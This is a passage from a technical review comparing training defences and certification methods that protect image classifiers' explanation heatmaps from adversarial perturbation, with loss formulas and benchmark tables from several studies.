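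The developer must also decide which target explanations to defend against. An attacker who wants a wrong label on CIFAR-10 has nine to choose from, but there are far more possible heatmaps. Even if each pixel of a 32 × 32 heatmap could only be on or off, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ of them, and real scores vary continuously. Training against untargeted attacks avoids the choice in principle, because a limit on how far the explanation can move applies to every target, but in practice PGD may not find the perturbation that moves the explanation furthest.

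### PGD training, TRADES, MART and their extensions

In the losses below, p(x) is the list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy. PGD training minimises

T = CE(p(x̃), y)

This asks for the correct label on the attacked image and ignores the clean one. The explanation-aware version, X-PGD-AT, adds an equivalent requirement for the heatmap:

T = CE(p(x̃), y) + λ · d(h(x̃), h₀(x))

Here h₀(x) is the explanation the network gave for the clean image before adversarial training. It serves as the label for the explanation because datasets rarely include correct explanations, and researchers disagree about whether correct explanations exist. Hahnemann and colleagues also argue against using human annotations as the reference, since these could force the network to use the features people use.

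TRADES starts from the observation that an attacked image can be misclassified for two reasons. Either the network already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but the image lies too close to the class boundary. The loss has one term for each:

T = CE(p(x), y) + λₚ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the probabilities on the attacked image depart from those on the clean image. This term does not use the correct label, so λₚ lets the developer trade accuracy against stability. X-TRADES adds two terms:

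λ₁ · d(h(x), h₀(x)) + λ₂ · d(h(x), h(x̃))

The first keeps the clean explanation close to the original network's, and the second keeps the attacked explanation close to the clean one. If both distances are small, h(x̃) is also close to h₀(x), which X-PGD-AT trains for directly.

MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong even without an attack:

T = BCE(p(x̃), y) + λₚ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) · (1 − p_y(x))

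BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which penalises high probabilities for wrong classes as well as a low probability for the correct one. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is 0.05 for a clean image whose correct class has a probability of 95%, and 0.8 for one whose correct class has 20%. X-MART adds

λ₁ · d(h(x̃), h₀(x)) + λ₂ · d(h(x), h(x̃)) · (1 − d(h(x), h₀(x)))

The first term is the one from X-PGD-AT. The second uses the same form of weighting as MART, but MART's weight is largest where the clean prediction is worst, while this one is largest where the clean explanation is still close to the original. The network can therefore lower the term by letting its clean explanation drift. The weighting has little effect under mean squared error, where heatmaps 0.05 apart give a weight of 0.95, so the term is almost the same as the last one in X-TRADES.

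### Robust attribution regularisation

Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed an earlier method, robust attribution regularisation (RAR), based on Integrated Gradients. They use the clean image as the baseline and the attacked image as the input, and they explain the training loss instead of a class score. The resulting scores IG(x, x̃) divide the change in the loss among the pixels. There are two versions of the objective:

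IG-NORM: CE(p(x), y) + λ · max over x̃ of ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁

IG-SUM-NORM: max over x̃ of [ CE(p(x̃), y) + λ · ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ ]

By completeness, the scores add up to CE(p(x̃), y) − CE(p(x), y). If IG-NORM used this sum instead of the norm, with λ = 1, it would reduce to PGD training. The norm stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out. If a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one pixel and lowers it by 3 through another, the sum is 0 but the norm is 6.

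The penalty limits how strongly individual pixels can affect the loss, but it does not directly measure how far the heatmap moves. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that for a one-layer network with a standard loss, IG-NORM with λ = 1 is identical to PGD training under the L∞ norm. The class score of such a network is linear, so a simple gradient heatmap cannot change, yet the penalty is still positive.

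The table shows how the method performed against the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on Integrated Gradients heatmaps. Each cell gives robust accuracy, followed by top-k overlap. The datasets are Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German road signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower).

| Dataset | Standard | PGD training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
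| MNIST | 0% / 47% | 92% / 63% | 81% / 71% | 88% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% / 39% | 73% / 46% | 66% / 59% | 70% / 72% |
| GTSRB | 21% / 54% | 83% / 69% | 75% / 75% | 77% / 74% |
| Flower | 0% / 8% | 42% / 56% | 24% / 65% | 47% / 66% |

Both versions kept more of the top features in place than PGD training did, but had somewhat lower robust accuracy on three datasets. The exception was IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, where its five-point lead amounts to seven of the 136 test images. By rank correlation, IG-NORM was slightly worse than PGD training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778), although Chen, Wu and colleagues describe their models as consistently better at keeping explanations stable.

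The optimisation was difficult. When training with IG-NORM on MNIST stopped, the prediction loss was about 1 while the norm was still between 10 and 20. Training became unstable as networks got deeper, possibly because of the second derivatives. A large λ prevented training from converging.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, use the image itself as the reference. If the gradient resembles the image, and an attacked image resembles the clean one, then the two gradients must resemble each other. For the correct class's score s_y, the triangle inequality gives

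max ‖∇s_y(x + v) − ∇s_y(x)‖ ≤ 2 · max ‖∇s_y(x + v) − (x + v)‖ + δ

where both maxima are over ‖v‖ ≤ δ. Their method, ART, uses the alignment loss

L_align(x̃) = log(1 + exp( d(∇s_y(x̃), x̃) − d(∇s_j(x̃), x̃) ))

where d is the cosine distance and j is the wrong class with the highest score. The loss pulls the correct class's gradient towards the image and pushes the wrong class's gradient away from it. Cosine distance is useful because gradients and images have different scales. The attack maximises L_align in three PGD steps, and the network then minimises CE(p(x̃), y) + 0.5 · L_align(x̃).

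The bound does not explain the results well. On CIFAR-10, the version with Euclidean distance, which follows the bound most closely, reached a top-k overlap of 68%. Penalising the change in the gradient directly reached 75%. Cosine distance raised the figure to 91%, and the wrong-class term raised it to 93%.

The next table compares ART with PGD training under the same top-k attack on Integrated Gradients, with δ = 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

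| Dataset | Overlap, standard | Overlap, PGD training | Overlap, ART | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, ART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 69% | 93% | 44% | 38% |
| SVHN | 60% | 40% | 61% | 50% | 44% |
| GTSRB | 69% | 86% | 92% | 87% | 85% |
| Flower | 38% | 81% | 80% | 70% | 33% |

ART clearly did best on CIFAR-10. It also resisted targeted attacks there better than PGD training did, with an overlap of 71% against 32%. On SVHN, it barely improved on standard training by this measure, although its rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73. PGD training made the top features on SVHN less stable than standard training did. On Flower, ART gave no clear benefit for explanations and less than half the robust accuracy of PGD training.

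Singh and colleagues also report better results for ART than for RAR, but they took the RAR figures from the original paper, which used a smaller network. With their larger network, PGD training alone reached an overlap of 81% on Flower, compared with 56% in the experiments of Chen, Wu and colleagues. Much of ART's advantage over RAR may therefore come from the larger network.

In a further test, Singh and colleagues changed the attack loss by adding cross-entropy to A, so that the attack targeted the prediction as well as the alignment. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 38% to 52%, higher than with PGD training, but top-k overlap fell from 93% to 74% and clean accuracy from 90% to 85%.

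All these overlap figures come from attacks of 50 or 100 steps. Hahnemann and colleagues needed 200 or more steps for Grad-CAM, so longer attacks might lower the figures.

### A general framework

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote a general objective that works with any differentiable explanation method, distance and reference explanation r(x). It has two forms:

CE(p(x), y) + λ · max over x̃ of d(h(x̃), r(x))

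max over x̃ of [ CE(p(x̃), y) + λ · d(h(x̃), r(x)) ]

The first form of the framework protects only the explanation, and the second also protects the prediction. PGD training is the second form with λ = 0. IG-NORM is the first form with the clean image as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. ART's alignment term also fits the framework.

Ivankay and colleagues tested two methods, AAT and AdvAAT, which correspond to the first and second forms. Both use Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline and the distance (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the Pearson correlation, a smooth substitute for rank measures. For r(x), they used the current network's explanation of the clean image.

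Ivankay and colleagues compared the two methods with PGD training, IG-SUM-NORM and ART on five image datasets, averaging three runs each. They report more stable explanations than any competitor on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and results comparable to the best on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a reduced version of ImageNet. They also found that the measured robustness depended significantly on how closely the attack's softplus curve followed the ReLU, so testing only one setting can make a network look more robust than it is.

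### Random and structured perturbations

Two other methods train on perturbed inputs without searching for the worst ones. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented the first, ATEX, in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. They wanted to avoid second derivatives, so their loss contains only predictions. The method relies on the fact that a function's gradient points along a direction n if the function does not change in any direction perpendicular to n.

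ATEX computes the direction n of the original network's SmoothGrad explanation at x. It moves the image a random distance along n to a point xᵢ, and then a random distance perpendicular to n to a point xₚ. With p₀ for the original network's probabilities and L for a loss that compares two predictions, training minimises

T = L(p(x), p₀(x)) + α · Σ L(p(xₚ), p₀(xᵢ))

The first term preserves the predictions on clean images. The second trains the new network to predict at xₚ what the original predicted at xᵢ, so that the perpendicular move does not change the prediction.

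This approach does little to remove a small, fast wave, because the wave hardly affects predictions. Suppose n is (1, 0) in the two-feature classifier. A move perpendicular to n then changes only x₂, which changes the margin by at most 0.02. The training loss barely changes, even though the explanation can change from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

Tang and colleagues attacked simple gradient heatmaps on two datasets and compared ATEX with a network that used softplus, but not with adversarial training. Under the untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST, top-k overlap was 75% with ATEX and 67% without it at a radius of 0.02, and 70% and 48% at 0.08. Clean accuracy was 88.4% in the first case and 87.0% in the second. ATEX also did better on MNIST, except in top-k overlap under the targeted attack at radius 0.02, where it scored 70% and the softplus network scored 73%. Hahnemann and colleagues found that ATEX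 was the slowest method they timed, at 757 seconds per epoch, mainly because its sampling could not run on two processors at once.

The second method is the cosine robust criterion (CRC) of Joo and colleagues (2023). As Hahnemann and colleagues describe it, CRC adds uniform random noise within the L∞ ball to a copy of a clean image, then compares the explanations of the two images. It uses both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, which also detects changes in overall scale. Joo and colleagues designed CRC to defend against attacks that preserve the prediction, and evaluated it on the simple gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and two other explanation methods. An epoch takes 120 seconds, only slightly longer than in ordinary adversarial training.

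Random noise is cheap but finds little of what an attacker would find. For the simple gradient without absolute values and uniform noise u, the expected change is approximately

E[ ‖h(x + u) − h(x)‖² ] ≈ (δ²/3) · ‖H(x)‖²

which is the Hessian penalty with a different weight. Suppose the gradient bends along only one direction, and that direction involves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. The worst perturbation in the ball then moves the gradient 96 times as far as typical random noise does.

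### Which explanation serves as the reference

| Method | Perturbation | Reference explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-PGD-AT | worst case | original network, clean image |
| X-TRADES, X-MART | worst case | original and current network, clean image |
| AAT, AdvAAT | worst case | current network, clean image |
| ART | worst case | the image itself |
| ATEX | random, structured | original network's smoothed gradient, indirectly |
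| CRC | random | current network, clean image |

If the reference is the current network's explanation of the clean image, the penalty is d(h(x), h(x̃)), which is zero for a network that gives every input the same heatmap. Hahnemann and colleagues raise this objection against RAR, which they adapt to other explanation methods by replacing its norm with this distance. The objection applies to their adaptation but not to the original RAR, whose penalty can be positive even when the explanation never changes.

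Training a model to produce a constant heatmap is difficult with Integrated Gradients, because of completeness, but easier with Grad-CAM. Many convolutional networks average each of the last activation maps over all its cells before classifying. Replacing every cell's value with its map's average would leave such a network's predictions unchanged but make every Grad-CAM heatmap flat.

With h₀(x) as the reference, a constant heatmap no longer brings the penalty to zero. Under mean squared error, the best constant heatmap is the average of the original heatmaps, and the remaining penalty is their variance across images. The penalty therefore discourages constant heatmaps effectively if the original heatmaps differ a lot. If the object is nearly always in the centre of the picture, the variance may be too small for this to work well.

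Hahnemann and colleagues call FAR equivalent to X-PGD-AT. The two are equivalent if the developer supplies the original network's explanations as r(x), which the framework allows. AAT and AdvAAT use the current network's explanations instead, so a constant heatmap would minimise their explanation term.

A fixed reference preserves the original network's faults. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, the heatmaps highlighted the watermark. If adversarial training made that classifier rely on the horse instead, an accurate heatmap would highlight the horse, and the penalty would push the heatmap back towards the watermark.

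## How the training defences compare under attack

The developers of these defences tested them on different networks, explanation methods and attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. In a working paper submitted for publication, Hahnemann and colleagues put nine of the defences through the same attacks. They found that ordinary adversarial training, which ignores explanations, protected explanations better than most methods designed to do so. Chen and colleagues had earlier argued that robust predictions and robust explanations are not strongly linked.

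### The design of the 2026 comparison

Hahnemann and colleagues started from three ResNet20 networks that each classified at least 91.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They trained them further with each defence, then attacked the predictions and the Grad-CAM heatmaps with δ = 8/255. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the heatmap show a square, whatever the image. For the explanation-aware methods, they trained a separate network against each type of attack.

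Each attack ran for 500 PGD steps with full access to the network. The researchers searched for the best step size and explanation weight separately for each defended network, because an attack tuned for one network can fail on another just because its steps are too large. This makes their results more trustworthy than those of tests that reuse one attack, but the search took most of the computing time. Repeating the study, which covered 435 networks, would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors.

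Mean squared error, used to measure the distance between heatmaps, is hard to interpret by itself, so seven people judged sample heatmaps as either close to the square or too far from it. A threshold of 0.084 best matched their majority votes. Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They judged only the resemblance to a square, so the fooling rate does not show how often a heatmap would mislead someone about a prediction.

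The next table lists the measures for explanations, where h is the defended network's explanation, h₀ is the original network's, and t is the attacker's target. All distances are averages over the test images.

| Measure | What it compares | Defender wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgeability | d(h(x̃), t) | high |
| Fooling rate | share of images with d(h(x̃), t) below the threshold | low |
| Vulnerability | d(h(x̃), h(x)) | low |
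| Fidelity | d(h(x), h₀(x)) | low |
| Deviation | d(h(x̃), h₀(x)) | low |

The names "forgeability" and "fidelity" are misleading, because high forgeability means the attacker stays far from the target and low fidelity means the defence has hardly changed the clean heatmaps. A defence that gave every input the same heatmap would score perfectly on vulnerability, but its high fidelity value would show how much it had changed the clean heatmaps.

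### Results for each type of attack

Without a defence, the targeted dual attack almost always worked. Robust accuracy was 0% in both a preliminary test and the main comparison, with fooling rates of 99.3% and 99.8% respectively. The table shows the main results for the two targeted attacks. Where it gives two clean accuracies, the first is for the network trained against the prediction-preserving attack and the second is for the one trained against the dual attack.

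| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, prediction-preserving | Fooling rate, dual | Robust accuracy, dual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 38.0% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% / 77.8% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% / 81.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.2% |
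| X-MART | 83.5% / 80.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| RAR, adapted | 87.1% / 82.1% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 31.1% | 1.3% |

The methods differed most under the prediction-preserving attack. The three ordinary adversarial training methods almost completely stopped it, although their training included no attacks on explanations. X-PGD-AT and RAR were trained on this attack but did no better than an undefended network. Results were similar for the untargeted version, which moved the undefended network's heatmaps by 0.33 on average, compared with about 0.02 after ordinary adversarial training, 0.04 after X-TRADES and 0.30 after X-PGD-AT.

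All seven adversarial training methods stopped the dual attacker from drawing a square in the heatmap, but not from changing the label. With PGD training, the network misclassified 65% of the attacked images, compared with 24% of the clean ones. ATEX and CRC did almost nothing to protect predictions, which they were not designed to do, and only partly protected heatmaps.

Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is better than the specialised defences. That is clearly true for ATEX and CRC, but less so for X-TRADES. Under the untargeted dual attack, X-TRADES and TRADES had almost the same robust accuracy (31.0% and 31.4%). X-TRADES had higher clean accuracy (81.8% against 79.8%), and its heatmaps moved less (0.018 against 0.029).

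X-TRADES also has an advantage if the clinic's developer fears only the competitor who changes heatmaps but not labels. When trained against the targeted version of that attack, X-TRADES stopped the attack as well as TRADES did, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher. But the same network had a robust accuracy of only 3% under the targeted dual attack, so this choice would be dangerous if the developer had misjudged the attacker.

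Explanation-preserving attacks remained a serious problem with all seven adversarial training methods, and robust accuracy was between 31% and 38%. After PGD training, the attacked heatmaps still had an average correlation of 0.88 with the clean ones, so checking them would have given little warning of the attack. The study counts low vulnerability as a success for the defender here too, even though it helps this attacker, so only robust accuracy measures how well the defence worked.

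The results for prediction-only attacks overstate robustness. With PGD training, robust accuracy was 45.5% against these attacks and 35.0% against explanation-preserving attacks. But a prediction-only attacker could use any input that the explanation-preserving attacker finds, so the true robust accuracy against prediction-only attacks is at most 35.0%. The prediction-only attack was probably weaker partly because, unlike the explanation-preserving and dual attacks, it did not aim at the most probable wrong class.

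Ordinary adversarial training did not stabilise heatmaps by making them all alike. On clean images, the average correlation with the original network's heatmaps was 0.73 for PGD training and 0.78 for TRADES, compared with 0.34 for CRC. The remaining difference from the original heatmaps is not necessarily a fault, because a network that relies on different features should produce different heatmaps.

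### Which training attacks protect explanations

The researchers also tested each explanation-aware network against attacks it had not trained on. The table gives the fooling rate under the targeted prediction-preserving attack for each attack used in training.

| Training attack | X-PGD-AT | X-TRADES | X-MART | RAR, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction-only | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
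| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, targeted | 99.9% | 0.2% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 99.2% | 2.9% | 32.5% | 98.6% |
| Dual, targeted | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Dual, untargeted | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Every network trained on attacks against the label resisted this attack on the heatmap, and the only networks that failed had been trained on attacks that preserve the label. This suggests that learning to resist label changes stabilised the heatmaps.

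Despite these failures, a network this small may still be able to produce stable heatmaps. Under the targeted prediction-preserving attack, deviation was 0.163 without a defence, 0.146 after X-PGD-AT and 0.040 after ordinary PGD training. PGD training therefore reduced deviation far more than X-PGD-AT, which explicitly penalises it. Hahnemann and colleagues report that their search found satisfactory settings for this attack only with X-TRADES.

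Only X-TRADES worked, possibly because of how its training loss handles predictions. RAR and X-TRADES both penalise the distance between clean and attacked heatmaps, so that penalty may not explain the difference. A prediction-preserving attacker pushes the image towards its correct label while altering the heatmap. X-PGD-AT, X-MART and the adapted RAR calculate the classification loss on this altered image, which is easier to classify than the original. X-TRADES calculates it on the clean image and separately penalises differences between the two predictions. Testing this explanation would require swapping the classification losses and leaving everything else unchanged.

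The researchers also tested whether protection depends on the target heatmap. They trained networks against a target that highlights one half of the image, then attacked them with the opposite half as the target. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%. This is encouraging for developers who cannot predict the attacker's target, but the study gives no results for an undefended network with these half-image targets, which may simply be harder to produce than a square. The judges also agreed less about the left-half target, with a kappa of 0.45.

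### Costs and fairness of the comparison

Explanation-aware training takes about six times as long per epoch as PGD training, and tuning adds far more time. At the reported speeds, ten epochs of PGD training take about 15 minutes, while the 30 three-epoch trials used to tune X-PGD-AT take about 15 hours. X-TRADES needed twice as many trials. The developer has to repeat this tuning for each type of attack. ATEX is also slow, taking about 42 hours for its 200 epochs.

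The amount of training also differed. According to the main text, the explanation-aware networks trained for three epochs and the best ones for three more, but the appendix lists ten epochs for every method except ATEX and CRC. This discrepancy matters less than the difference in batch size, which was 1,000 images for the explanation-aware methods and 128 for the ordinary ones. With 40,000 training images, the explanation-aware networks took 240 steps in six epochs or 400 in ten, compared with about 3,130 for ordinary adversarial training. They may have done worse partly because they took far fewer steps.

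Differences between the explanation-aware networks may also partly reflect their learning rates, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate can stabilise explanations without any special loss.

The rule for choosing settings also put the explanation-aware methods at a disadvantage in robust accuracy. For targeted attacks, robust accuracy made up an eighth of the score and heatmap measures made up three quarters, so the rule traded robust accuracy for better heatmaps. A fair comparison would vary the loss weights for all methods and compare networks with the same clean accuracy.

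ATEX and CRC were tested with their published settings. Their inventors had not evaluated them on Grad-CAM, and tuning might have improved their results. The ordinary methods were also untuned, which makes their good results more impressive.

The comparison covers one small dataset, one architecture and one explanation method. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger datasets and models but have not tested this. They also say the reason for their main result is unclear.

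Grad-CAM may be a favourable case. ResNet20 averages each of its final activation maps over the image, then adds up these averages with fixed weights to get a class score. If s is the class score before its conversion to a probability, b is a constant, and h is the heatmap before enlargement, then

Σᵢ hᵢ(x) = s(x) − b

The heatmap spreads the class score over the cells of the image. A stable score fixes the heatmap's total but not its shape, so this equation does not fully explain the result. But it shows that the prediction and the heatmap depend directly on the same activations, which adversarial training may stabilise. A simple gradient heatmap has no such direct link to the score because it depends on the score's slope.

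### Evidence that the two kinds of robustness can separate

Chen and colleagues tested explanation methods based on gradients and backpropagation, and did not test Grad-CAM. They wanted to know whether explanation robustness can change while robust accuracy stays the same. To find out, they added a term to PGD training that compares the explanations of an image with and without random Gaussian noise u:

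T = CE(p(x̃), y) + λ · ‖h(x + u) − h(x)‖²

A positive λ trains the network to keep the two explanations similar, and a negative λ trains it to make them differ. The table shows the distance to the target heatmap at the start and end of an attack, as in the TRADES experiment. These results are for ResNet18, with gradient times input as the explanation. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

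| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Start (×10⁻⁷) | End (×10⁻⁷) | End as share of start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 81.3% | 0.0% | 14.0 | 6.1 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, positive λ | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, negative λ | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% |
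| Tiny ImageNet | standard | 28.3% | 0.0% | 1.13 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD | 26.3% | 10.8% | 3.12 | 2.35 | 75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, positive λ | 26.0% | 10.8% | 1.97 | 1.44 | 73% |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, negative λ | 26.1% | 10.7% | 4.41 | 3.02 | 68% |

On CIFAR-10, the final distance differed more than fourfold between positive and negative λ, while robust accuracy stayed near 29%. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns with other datasets, architectures and explanation methods, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. Their main text says a positive λ makes explanations less robust, which matches their measurements, but their conclusion section says it makes them more robust.

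The starting distances weaken their argument, because most of the difference between the two signs of λ existed before the attack began. Chen and colleagues observe that a negative λ concentrates the heatmap on fewer pixels and that concentrated heatmaps start farther apart. Suppose the scores in each heatmap add up to 1. Two heatmaps that each mark a single, different pixel have a squared distance of 2. If each heatmap instead spreads its scores evenly over 100 pixels, with no overlap, the squared distance is 0.02. A user would see two completely different heatmaps in both cases. The final distance therefore partly measures how concentrated the heatmaps are.

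The results differ when robustness is measured by the share of the starting distance that remains after the attack. PGD training raised this share from 44% to 68% on CIFAR-10 and from 47% to 75% on Tiny ImageNet, so by this measure robust predictions did bring more robust explanations. The extra term gave no further benefit, as a positive λ barely changed the share and a negative λ lowered it.

Their TRADES experiment is better evidence that prediction robustness and explanation robustness are separate. As the weight α rose from 0 to 10, a small convolutional network's robust accuracy rose from 0% to 35%, but its explanation robustness, measured by the remaining share, hardly changed.

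When X-TRADES trained a network on the targeted prediction-preserving attack, the network's heatmaps resisted that attack, but an attacker targeting both the prediction and the explanation could still change nearly all its predicted labels. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network with robust explanations also makes robust predictions.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In every direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, PGD training left attacked explanations farther from the attacker's targets than standard training did, which agrees with the 2026 results. Neither study shows that robust predictions guarantee robust explanations. In the earlier tests on SVHN, PGD training made the top features less stable, which is evidence against a general rule.

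Explanation-aware training may help gradient-based methods even if it is unnecessary for Grad-CAM. Singh and colleagues' alignment training clearly beat PGD training at stabilising Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, though only under short attacks.

### Recent work and a test that could settle the question

Other recent papers still combine adversarial training with additional measures. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) examines how training affects the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients, and pairs adversarial training with smoothing the network's feature maps. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) extends the adversarial training loop with an explicit objective for aligning explanations.

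*Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) is based on the hypothesis that interpretability and robustness reinforce each other. It uses LIME to identify irrelevant or unstable features, then suppresses them through input masking, gradient penalties and adversarial training. Adversarial training improves robustness by itself, so a gain from the combination would not show that better explanations caused the robustness.

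Any link may also be weaker outside image classification. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret but can make explanations less faithful for other types of data. The malware detectors and time-series classifiers discussed earlier would need their own tests.

An experiment to settle the question should start from the same networks and independently vary whether the training attack targets the label and whether the loss includes an explanation term. All versions should have the same number of training steps, batch size, attack strength and tuning effort. Each should be trained with several loss weights, so that researchers can compare networks with equal clean and robust accuracy. They should then attack Grad-CAM, the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients on every network, and report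 both the starting and final distances.

If the explanation term made no difference for any of the three methods at equal robust accuracy, ordinary adversarial training would be the better choice because it takes less computation. If the term helped only the two gradient-based methods, the 2026 finding would be specific to Grad-CAM. If it helped Grad-CAM too, unequal training would probably explain why the term seemed useless in the 2026 comparison.

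The experiment should also separate changes in the explanation from changes in the model's output. An undefended network's class scores can change a lot within δ, and its heatmaps may change for that reason alone. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a measure that compares explanations only between inputs with the same predicted class and similar scores for it. If adversarial training still made heatmaps more stable on such pairs, its benefit would go beyond keeping the output steady. This measure can help explain why heatmaps become more stable, but it would understate the danger from attackers, who can choose inputs with very different scores.

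## Guarantees that no attack within a given radius can succeed

The comparisons of training defences use attacks that researchers chose and tuned, but the definitions of robustness cover every x̃ within δ of x. An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst possible change. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) warn that attackers defeated similar defences for predictions by adapting to them.

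A certificate calculates an upper limit on the change that any input in the ball can cause. The true worst case lies between the change caused by the strongest attack found and this limit. If the limit is at most ε, the system satisfies the definition around x, but a higher limit doesn't establish whether it does. For example, Wicker and colleagues could not certify a normally trained network's explanations on small chest X-rays, although the network resisted their attacks well.

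The clinic can compute a certificate for each photograph it receives, even if an attacker has altered it. If the attacker changed the photograph by at most δ, the original lies within δ of the received version, so the certificate covers both. The clinic could refer photographs without a certificate to a doctor.

### Linear regions of ReLU networks

If an input moves without switching any of the network's ReLUs between zero and positive output, it stays in one linear region, where the gradient of every class score is constant. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) calculates how far an input can move before the first ReLU switches.

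Let zⱼ(x) be the number that enters the j-th ReLU. Until some ReLU switches, zⱼ is linear in x, so it reaches zero at a distance of |zⱼ(x)|/‖∇zⱼ(x)‖. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

δ = minⱼ |zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖

The earlier function min(x, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 0.9, the ReLU's input is 0.1 and the gradient of that input has length 1, so the certified radius is 0.1, exactly the distance to the kink at x = 1.

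For the simple gradient of one fixed class, this certifies Loc|ExplEq around x, where the distance between inputs is Euclidean. If the system explains its current prediction, the certificate covers only pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, because the explanation can change abruptly when the predicted class changes. The certificate does not extend to Integrated Gradients, because the path from the baseline usually crosses many linear regions.

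The regions are tiny in normally trained networks. To enlarge them, Lee and colleagues add a penalty for each ReLU:

‖∇zⱼ(x)‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zⱼ(x)|)

This keeps zⱼ away from zero and makes it change slowly. The table gives their results for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
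| With penalty | 98% | 0.009 | 0.11 |
| With stronger penalty on small zⱼ | 97% | 0.030 | 0.43 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one brightness step moves the image a distance of 0.004, which is more than the median certificate after standard training covers. The best median covers a change of about seven steps in one pixel, or a quarter of a step in all 784 pixels at once.

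The calculation needs the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the input, which takes d + 1 forward passes that can run in parallel, where d is the number of input features. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, d is about 268,000, and Lee and colleagues did not compute certificates. They instead sampled gradients at nearby inputs, and the penalty reduced the median of the largest change they found only from 1,118 to 1,047. Training takes less computation than certification because a few randomly chosen input features are enough to estimate the penalty. On MNIST, a training step with three such features took 2.3 times as long as a standard one.

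In the network with 97% accuracy, some images of a 1 fell in the same linear region as images of a 7. The gradient for any fixed class is the same for both, so this certificate cannot rule out attacks that change the label.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions (2018)* uses the same regions to protect the prediction. Inside a region, the margin g between the predicted class and any other class is also linear, so it reaches zero at a distance of |g(x)|/‖∇g(x)‖. If this distance exceeds δ for every other class and no ReLU switches within δ, neither the label nor the gradient can change. The system therefore meets the joint requirement on prediction and explanation with ε = 0.

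### Intervals through the forward and backward pass

A linear region ends when even one ReLU switches, although the switch may hardly affect the gradient. Wicker and colleagues allow ReLUs to switch and calculate how far the gradient can move as a result.

The certificate starts with an interval from xᵢ − δ to xᵢ + δ for each feature, so it uses the L∞ norm. A layer with weights W and biases b turns inputs within r of a centre c into outputs within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer.

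The backward pass then bounds the slope of each ReLU. The slope is 1 if the ReLU's input interval is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the interval contains zero, the method allows any slope between 0 and 1. Multiplying these slopes by the weights, layer by layer, gives a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ for each entry of the gradient. Every gradient the attacker can produce lies within these limits.

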